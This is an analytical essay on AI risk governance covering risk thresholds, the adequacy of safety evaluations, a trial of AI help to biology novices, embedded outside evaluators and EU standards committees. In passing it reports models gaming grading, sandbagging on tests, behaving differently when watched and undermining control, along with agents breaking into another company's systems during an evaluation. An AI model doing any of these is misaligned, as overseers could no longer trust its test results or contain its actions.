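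Weinberg would have called this a trans-scientific question. Reactor analysts at least had records of how often pumps and generators fail, but nobody has comparable data on extinction, and the answer depends partly on what governments and companies will do. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty instead of risk, because nobody can calculate how likely or how bad the outcomes are. That makes the 5 per cent a poor basis for a precise limit, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, which would also be an estimate.

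The comparison also omits benefits. About nine Americans in 1,000 die each year. If AI led to medical advances that prevented a tenth of those deaths, the average person's yearly risk of dying would fall by 9 in 10,000. That is more than the 5 in 10,000 that the danger of extinction adds, so by this measure the average person would be safer with AI. But old people would benefit most from better medicine, while children would lose the most years of life in an extinction.

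This calculation also treats extinction as eight billion separate deaths. Safety engineers distinguish individual risk, one person's yearly chance of dying, from societal risk, the risk of events that kill many people at once. Both of the NRC's numerical objectives limit individual risk. Many people would think it far worse for everyone to die in one year than for the same number to die over a century, because extinction would also prevent any future generations. Better forecasts would not settle how much worse it is, because that is a value choice.

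### Whether technologists have taken over the decision

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI technologists have taken over the decision about how much risk is acceptable, which should be made democratically. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and by technologists they mean AI safety organisations as well as companies. They are mainly concerned with military AI, where they think talk of an arms race with China and of speculative "existential" risks has lowered safety standards.

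Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found probabilistic risk analysis, thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with estimating the risks. He thought a society that also lets technical experts decide which risks are acceptable is showing signs of autocracy.

Political appointees chose the NRC's safety goals after years of public consultation, which partly supports Khlaaf and Myers West. But they also report that Starr himself recommended limits for nuclear power, including an upper bound of 100 deaths a year per million people. Experts can propose a limit without taking over the decision, as long as somebody with political authority can reject it.

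Elected politicians could have decided how much risk from AI is acceptable, but they left the decision to AI companies. Governments at the Seoul summit encouraged companies to set thresholds. The EU's legislators did not define acceptable risk, and the Commission approved a Code of Practice that lets companies define it.

### Thresholds set by governments

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, also think industry alone must not decide, though they take catastrophic risks from AI more seriously than Khlaaf and Myers West do. They propose that researchers and civil society assess how severe the harms are, governments set the acceptable level of risk, and developers show that their models stay below it. One of their reasons is that tolerance for risk varies between countries. For example, damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be a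 catastrophe in a poor one.

They recommend specific thresholds as a starting point. For weapons of mass destruction, a model crosses the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" than existing sources, such as scientific papers and manuals, to someone planning or carrying out an attack. They would set the limit well below the capability they fear. For models that anyone can download, they suggest a limit about halfway to the one Anthropic defined by comparison with human experts, because the developer cannot withdraw such a model later.

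A threshold also needs a rule for deciding when a model has crossed it. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may raise beginners' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by no more than 10 percentage points. A trial finds an increase of 7 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 12. The model passes if the regulator uses the average and fails if it uses the upper end of the interval. Raman and colleagues mention both methods. Choosing between them is a question of inductive risk, because using the average makes it more likely that a dangerous model will be released, while using the upper end makes it more likely that a harmless one will be blocked.

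They also warn against judging a new model only by how much risk it adds beyond that of existing models. If each release is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the starting model, even though each increase is small.

A 2024 survey of AI experts, led by Risto Uuk, has been cited in support of having outsiders set risk thresholds. Between 51 and 78 per cent agreed that third parties should set the thresholds, and almost 97 per cent thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model crosses one. The experts' opinion deserves more weight on feasibility, which is a technical matter, than on who should decide. "Third parties" could also mean a panel of scientists, so the survey does not clearly support political control.

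### A public failure rate

Levy and Perl, researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, propose separating the value choice from the measurement. First, a public authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and specifies the conditions in which it applies. They call this a normative act. Engineers then use statistical tests to estimate an upper bound on the system's real failure rate and compare it with the authority's limit. The proposal is modeled on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

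Suppose the system is a car that brakes automatically. Engineers make many small random changes to an image from its camera and, each time, record the highest confidence score the system gives to any wrong answer. They check that these scores follow a bell curve, rescaling them if necessary, and use the curve to calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer.

Without the curve, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million times would take about three million tests without a failure. The curve greatly reduces the number of tests, but it brings back Weinberg's problem with low doses of radiation, because the answer depends on the shape of the curve where there are few observations or none. On networks of about 300 artificial neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation, the method's estimates were within 1 per cent of the true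 value. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell curve does not fit every kind of system, and mention language models given text with typing errors as a difficult case.

Their method also covers only a system's own random errors, not deliberate attacks, so it suits automatic braking much better than biological weapons, where an attacker would try one question after another until the model gave a useful answer. A government could still publish the failure rate it would accept for those risks, but nobody could yet certify that a model met it.

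### The case for waiting

Some people would rather leave the limit to companies or regulators until the estimates improve. Estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions, and Raman and colleagues concede that the results may be a very broad range instead of a clear line. A company could then meet almost any numerical target by choosing favourable assumptions, and its calculation would be a new kind of science charade. A legal demand for numbers can also delay protection, as it did for nine years with benzene.

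Capability tiers are easier to test, and companies can revise them faster than a legislature can amend a law. Regulators who read every company's framework can also compare them and press companies to improve the weakest ones. A taskforce of the Code's signatories has also discussed combining their forecasts of when models will reach higher risk levels, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

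These are good reasons not to write a precise probability into law yet, but they don't show that companies should choose the limit. A company that lacks a reliable estimate has to make the same value choice as a government, and it profits from releasing the model. Governments could also set capability tiers, and change them through a regulator when the evidence changes. The argument for letting regulators set the limit is therefore stronger, provided they have enough staff to question what companies tell them.

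The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how a company should divide the work of owning, overseeing, monitoring and checking its risks. It does not address how much risk the company may take.

### A warning, a lawsuit and a delay

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Researchers can test whether models do this, but not whether it will lead to a takeover by 2029. If "high" meant 10 per cent over three years, that would be about 3.5 per cent a year. A takeover might not kill everyone, but if it did, each person's annual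 risk of death would be about 70,000 times the nuclear goal.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations asked a court in San Francisco to act on such warnings, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity. These statements are evidence that the leaders took the danger seriously, or wanted to appear to, but they don't establish how large it is. A judge who had to decide whether the risk was acceptable would also have less to rely on than the Supreme Court had in the benzene case. The justices could send the question back to OSHA, but California has no agency responsible for setting an acceptable level of risk from AI.

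On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a much smaller step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

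Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI may develop, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's competitors could keep training. A government could require every company to wait, but it would first have to decide how much risk justifies a delay and what a company must show before it can resume.

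## Adequate evaluation: when a safety test is good enough

A limit on risk is only useful if somebody can tell whether a model has crossed it. To find out, companies and regulators rely on evaluations, which test what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless, so the EU's Code of Practice sets rules for the tests as well.

### What the Code requires of a test

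Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk, companies must use testing methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, which "goes beyond best practice". Other requirements are more specific:

- A test must measure what it is supposed to measure, its results must hold outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them.
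- Testers must be at least as good at bringing out the model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about. This is called elicitation.
- They must guard against sandbagging, which means that a model deliberately does badly on a test.
- They need relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years' work in the field, and enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.
- Qualified outsiders must test the model too, with two exceptions.

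Elicitation can greatly change a test result. Suppose a model answers 5 out of 100 dangerous questions and refuses the rest. A tester who stops there will record 5 per cent, but one who retrains the model to stop refusing may find that it can answer 80.

A company doesn't need outside testers if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk, and the company must not foresee any new way for it to cause harm. Any model on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference, provided the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The drafters therefore presumed that the older models were safe enough, although nobody had tested them to the Code's standard.

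The other exception is for companies that cannot find qualified testers, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

### Who decides whether the test was good enough

The company first chooses the methods, judges whether they are state of the art and picks the outside testers. It then defends these choices in its report to the AI Office. The report must include all the relevant results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can ask for more samples or run their own tests.

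Nobody has to approve the tests before the company releases the model. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly sends an interim version that justifies the release. Officials may therefore find a flaw in a test after the public has started using the model.

Specialists can say whether a method is out of date, or whether a known technique would have got more out of the model, but they can't say how much effort is "adequate". Another month of testing will nearly always find something, so when to stop depends on how bad it would be to miss a dangerous ability and how bad the delay would be. The companies also do much of the leading research on testing, so they help define the state of the art by which the AI Office judges them.

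### From a feared attack to a decision

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind tests for misuse. Its researchers describe a plausible attack, choose tasks that stand in for it, decide what score would be worrying and run the test. The table applies these steps to a beginner who uses a chatbot to make a known virus.

| Step | Example | What evidence contributes | What somebody has to judge |
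|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A beginner wants to make a dangerous virus | Past attacks, and which steps people find hardest | Which attackers and attacks to plan for |
| Proxy task | Beginners try to make a harmless virus | How closely the steps resemble the real ones | Which differences are tolerable |
| Threshold | AI doubles their success rate | Rough estimates of how many attacks would follow | How much extra risk is acceptable |
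| Result | Success rates with and without AI | The counts and their margin of error | What counts as success, and how much uncertainty to allow |
| Decision | Release the model, add safeguards or hold it back | How well the safeguards work | Whether the benefits justify the remaining risk |

If the model scores below the threshold, the developer can argue that it is unable to cause the harm and needs no special safeguards, which Shah and colleagues call an "inability" safety case. If it scores above the threshold, a red team (testers who play the attackers) tries to get past the safeguards. Real attackers may put in far more effort than a company's testers, so Google DeepMind's approach gives its red teams advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences. The right size for this advantage is a matter of judgement. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that although red teams can measure how hard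 it is to reach a dangerous ability, researchers still have to work out what this implies about overall risk.

Written questions are the cheapest proxy, and by 2025 leading models were beating experts on biology benchmarks. But somebody who can describe a laboratory procedure can't necessarily carry it out, so a high score may be weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the model's help.

### A trial with 153 beginners

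*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in the first group could use the internet but no AI. The 77 in the second could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

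For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus).

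Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. The secondary results were more favourable to AI:

- In the AI group, 68.8 per cent managed to grow the cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group. This narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent significance level (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, which was significant.
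- The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.
- The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

In the transcripts, the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. These errors may be why AI did not help more, since beginners may not have known enough to notice them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

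Even this careful experiment required judgement about what counted as success. After the sessions ended, the researchers lowered the amount of virus a participant had to produce. The new requirement was a fifth of the original, which few participants were likely to reach because the researchers had handed out too little DNA. The researchers did not yet know who belonged to which group, so they could not have favoured either one. The pathologists who reclassified Dow's rat tumours were less protected against bias, because they could guess the doses from the damaged livers.

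### What the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At those rates, 75 people per group would have given them a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Experts and professional forecasters also overestimated the rates, predicting 12 and 27 per cent.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent. The most likely outcome is then about four successes in the internet group and eight in the AI group. But if four people succeed without AI, at least 12 must succeed with it for the difference to be significant on the researchers' test. Across all possible outcomes, the trial would detect a true doubling only about one time in five. Hong and colleagues give a somewhat higher figure of 36 per cent, but for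 detecting a doubling of the odds, starting from the 6.6 per cent success rate they observed. To get back to a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, they would have needed about 500 people in each group.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

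Suppose a government wants to restrict any model that doubles a beginner's chance of success. The same nine successes could keep the model on the market or get it restricted, depending on who has the burden of proof. If officials have to prove that the model is dangerous, it stays on the market, because the trial found no significant increase. If the company has to prove that the increase is smaller than a doubling, the model is restricted, because the interval extends to 2.62. Treating "no significant difference" as "safe" is therefore a decision about inductive risk, since it means accepting a high chance of missing a real danger in order to avoid a false alarm.

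Hong and colleagues concluded that the models "did not substantially increase" beginners' completion of complex procedures. This fairly describes what they saw, but it is too strong as a claim about what the models can do. They say that the trial was too small and that nobody should use it to estimate the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, for example, and a determined attacker could practise for longer. But the participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would first have to set up.

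Regulators who insist on the best evidence will usually get it after people have stopped using the models tested. This trial took eight weeks, and the results appeared six months later, when newer models had already replaced most of those it tested. A trial with 1,000 participants would have cost several times as much and might have taken even longer.

### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Companies have to decide sooner than that. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with known biological weapons. By acting without claiming to have shown that the model was dangerous, Anthropic in effect put the burden of proof on itself. By September 2026, it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached this lower threshold.

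In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for help with novel weapons. If that was wrong, the model lacks safeguards that Anthropic itself thinks it should have, whereas a mistake about Opus 5.5 and the lower threshold means that some biologists have to put up with unnecessary filters. The higher threshold is also harder to test. Researchers can ask beginners to make a harmless version of a known virus, but there is no comparably safe way to find out whether an expert could use a model to invent a worse one.

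The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests like these would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Testing assumes, as Shah and colleagues openly state, that abilities will not leap ahead when developers increase computing power and research effort gradually. If that holds, a company can set a warning threshold somewhat below the dangerous level and expect a model to reach it in time for the company to act. If it doesn't, one model may score well below the threshold and the next well above the dangerous level. Past tests can show how smooth progress has been, but they can't guarantee that it will stay smooth.

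### Who has to prove what

Reactor builders had to show that a plant was safe, but in the case of benzene the regulator, OSHA, had to show that the chemical was dangerous. In AI policy, people often argue about the burden of proof by arguing about what "evidence-based" means.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments should base AI rules on evidence and use the law to produce more of it. They recommended encouraging companies to test models before release and disclose more about safety, protecting outside researchers who examine models in good faith, and monitoring harm after release. Bommasani's coauthors included Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, who had led California's expert report.

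Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments that demand too much evidence before acting will systematically neglect some risks. They are most likely to neglect new and hard-to-measure dangers, which leave the least data. The paper pointed out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. It proposed 15 goals for laws that would help people find and study AI risks.

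The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, since both want laws that make companies reveal what they know. When evidence is still missing, Bommasani and colleagues put more emphasis on basing rules on credible findings, while Casper and colleagues stress that waiting for such findings is itself a policy and tends to favour the industry. The nine-year delay over benzene supports Casper and colleagues' concern.

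Shah and colleagues, who work for a developer, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which companies have to prepare for the most severe harms before there is clear evidence that models have the dangerous abilities. This is a reason to act early, but it doesn't determine who should have to prove what.

One good reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the model, the data and the money for tests. But no test can prove that a model is safe, just as no experiment on mice, however large, could have proved that low doses of radiation were harmless. A strict demand for proof of safety would therefore amount to a ban. A government could set a more precise standard, such as 95 per cent confidence that a model less than doubles a beginner's chance of success. Statisticians can check whether a company has met that standard, but the government would have to choose both numbers and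 consider that a small company may be unable to pay for a trial with 1,000 people.

The EU's rules divide the burden of justification between companies and officials. A company must justify its decision to release a model beforehand, but it doesn't need permission. After release, officials can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has given them "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Act does not apply that condition to restricting or withdrawing a model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but not to prove that a model is safe.

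### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo also notes that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo would gain work if evaluators had wider access, but the July incident supports its argument.

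In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar promise.

Anthropic started with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company uses evaluators because it can't publish safety information that would help criminals or competitors. It also names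 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

OpenAI chose four assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that developers use to align and control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
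- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests and find out how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

All four work within a scope agreed with the company. The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* let them publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agreed that it falls short of the promise, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this.

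### Redactions and independence

The first published results show how much the power to redact matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is both a safety reason and a commercial one, and readers can't tell which mattered more for a given passage.

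METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, but readers still can't check the reasoning. This matters because METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. Redactions were less of a problem in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

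Delays can also make a finding less useful, especially if it is published after the model's release. When outside evaluators test a model after its release, the Code bars the company from delaying or blocking publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, unless, for example, publishing would materially increase the risk. The company also can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. These protections don't clearly cover evaluators who work inside a company before a release.

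Some critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, but Gyges points out that financial auditors have to meet stricter rules on personal relationships.

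The novice trial shows how small this field is. One of its two senior authors works for METR. A member of SecureBio sat on the committee that decided which participants had attended enough sessions, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped with the study's design and operations. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, provided part of the funding. None of this proves bias, and the researchers guarded against it by registering their plan in advance and hiding who was in which group. But a government that wants experts without ties to the industry may find very few who know how to run such a test.

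Gyges is right that the comparison with bank supervisors is misleading, because a bank can't send its supervisors away or edit their reports. But METR is still some check, since an evaluator without legal powers can embarrass a company, and METR did report that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. The AI Office is in a stronger position because companies that sign the Code must give it unredacted reports on systemic-risk models, except where national security law requires redactions. Its officials may therefore see evidence that outside evaluators can't publish.

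## Standards committees: private experts writing rules about rights

The Code of Practice covers only general-purpose models, and only until harmonised standards for them exist. The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Its requirements for these systems are short and general. The company that provides the system must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and reduce each hazard until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify what level of accuracy is appropriate or who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

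Legislators left such details to harmonised standards. Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the AI standards at the Commission's request. Their members are the national standards bodies of European countries.

### How a harmonised standard is made

1. The Commission sends a request that lists the legal requirements the standards should cover. It made one for AI in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025.
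2. A joint committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the text. National standards bodies appoint the experts, who work by consensus. Commission officials attend without a vote.
3. The draft goes to an "enquiry", in which the national bodies vote and anyone with an interest can comment.
4. The national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote before CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
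5. The Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, the authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers. A company may instead work out for itself what the Act requires, but *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) predicted that few would, because following a standard is cheaper and safer. It concluded that the standards bodies would probably do "the real rule-making". It also noted that most companies would check their own compliance, so an outside inspector would rarely examine a system before its sale.

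### Who can afford to take part

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, looked at 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies. Academics made up 16 per cent and civil society 9 per cent. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's administration. The European Commission replied by citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

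The two counts may differ because a self-employed consultant can be an "independent" in one and a business representative in the other. Outsiders can't check this, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no documents showing the affiliations either.

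A headcount is also a poor guide to who can do the work. An expert who spent one day a week on a standard for four years would give it about 200 days, nearly a full working year. A large technology company can easily pay for that, but a small charity usually can't. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that consumer organisations lack the resources for these procedures, and that most of the communities affected by AI have no experience of them.

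EU law partly compensates by giving a recognised role to four organisations representing small firms, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups. Some have real influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation mostly just follows the work.

### What a committee decides when it sets a limit

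Citing Douglas, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that even "technical" safety standards contain value choices, such as how much risk to accept when the evidence is uncertain. A standard about fundamental rights contains more of them. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022), Orwat, Bareis and colleagues list several: which idea of fairness or privacy to adopt, which metric should represent it, how to add different risks together, how to balance conflicting values, and what level of risk is acceptable. They found that the Commission's draft of the Act spread these choices among different actors.

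Existing law offers only limited guidance. Orwat and colleagues note that judges usually apply it after the event, considering the circumstances of the case. Such rulings are hard to turn into a general rule that a company can apply to software before anyone has used it.

Consider a program that shortlists job applicants from two groups, with 100 people in each. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
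|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants shortlisted | 5 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 45% | 24% |
| Share of the shortlist who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The program is fair if fairness means making mistakes equally often in both groups, but not if it means giving both groups the same chance of an interview, because people in group A are almost twice as likely to get one. An employer might care most about the last row, where the groups also differ. As long as the groups contain different shares of qualified people, it is mathematically impossible for a useful program to make all three measures equal, so a committee that requires one of them is choosing between ideas of fairness. Someone who thinks past discrimination explains why group B has fewer qualified applicants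 will probably choose differently from someone who doesn't.

### Whether the EU may delegate these choices

A 1958 ruling by the European Court of Justice limits what European institutions can delegate to private bodies. The steelmaker Meroni had challenged a levy on scrap metal that private bodies had calculated. The court held that the coal and steel authority, a forerunner of the Commission, could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its supervision, but not wide discretion over policy.

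As long as everyone treated harmonised standards as private documents that the courts did not review, relying on them did not look like an unlawful transfer of the Commission's power to private bodies. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that this position was becoming untenable. The more the courts treat standards as law, the more the system looks like such a transfer. The AI Act makes a dispute over this more likely because so much of it concerns rights.

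Two later rulings moved in that direction. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose when an Irish builder sued the supplier of crushed rock that had swelled and damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret the harmonised standard for such materials because the standard formed part of EU law. The court also relied on the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting closely and check the result. The Commission has since tightened its supervision and now publishes references to standards in the legislative series of the Official Journal.

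In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations wanted free access to standards that the Commission had refused to disclose. Kroet reported that the judges found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. Until then, people generally had to buy the standards, at a few hundred euros each. The ruling threatens a source of income for the national bodies, which own the copyright and sell the copies.

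The Commission reads the second ruling narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when a reference to it appears in the Official Journal, so the public has no similar right to see the drafts, minutes and experts' contributions. People can therefore read a limit once it applies to them, but not the discussion in which the experts chose it.

Neither ruling decided whether the delegation is lawful. The Commission starts the process and can refuse to publish the reference, which supports its case. The European Parliament and national governments can also object afterwards, although the Commission then decides what to do. The weakness in its case is its own statement that it is "not empowered to interfere" with technical content that fits the law. If the law requires only "appropriate" accuracy, error rates of 2, 5 and 10 per cent might all fit, and the committee's choice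 would stand even though no public official had made it.

The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards does not resolve this. It requires drafters to avoid interpreting legal requirements and to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but they cannot turn "appropriate" into a number without interpreting it.

### The case for the committees

The Commission's main defence is that the work needs highly technical people who know the industry. It also considers it reasonable for companies to take an active part, since they have to use the standards. Officials who have never built such a system could easily demand a test that nobody can run. Consensus and national votes make it harder for one company to impose its preferences, and companies remain free to comply in another way.

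The EU also has decades of experience with this method, having tried since 1985 to confine product laws to essential requirements and leave the details to standards. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention separate European standards for trampolines, children's chemistry sets and "olfactory board games". But these standards deal mostly with physical injuries, which engineers know how to test for. Experience with them is good evidence that a committee can write a test for AI systems, but weaker evidence that it should decide how much discrimination is tolerable.

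Public supervision has had some effect. CEN and CENELEC could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable as a basis for the Act's quality management rules because it defines risk differently. International management standards generally define risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to other people.

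### Why most of the standards are late

The first standard written for the Act appeared in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers quality management, including how companies document and control the development of their systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that the standard took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission published the reference to it.

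Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government website, lists 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in development, but many of the published ones are reports or cover other matters, such as the skills of professional AI ethicists. The standards that companies most need were still drafts when the enquiries began in May:

| Subject | Start of the enquiry | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|
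| Cybersecurity | 7 May 2026 | January 2027 |
| Logging (automatic records of what a system does) | 28 May 2026 | May 2027 |

The dates come from two catalogue entries, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The second lists the logging enquiry as due in February 2025, so that enquiry started about 15 months late. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went to enquiry in May.

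Part of the delay was predictable, because a European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). At that pace, standards requested in 2023 would be ready in 2029, but the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and criticised their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together.

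In October 2025 the standards bodies decided that if the enquiry on a standard is positive, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary. A clause that a consumer group objects to may therefore be published unchanged. The measure saves time by giving up part of the consensus procedure that is supposed to make private drafting acceptable.

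### How the delay postponed the law

In 2026 legislators postponed the high-risk duties. In the amending regulation, the European Union (2026) justified the postponement by saying that the late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities and compliance checks, had made the burden on companies "heavier than expected". Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and national governments approved the change on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026).

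The duties for uses such as recruitment and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, as Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts, has until 2 August 2028.

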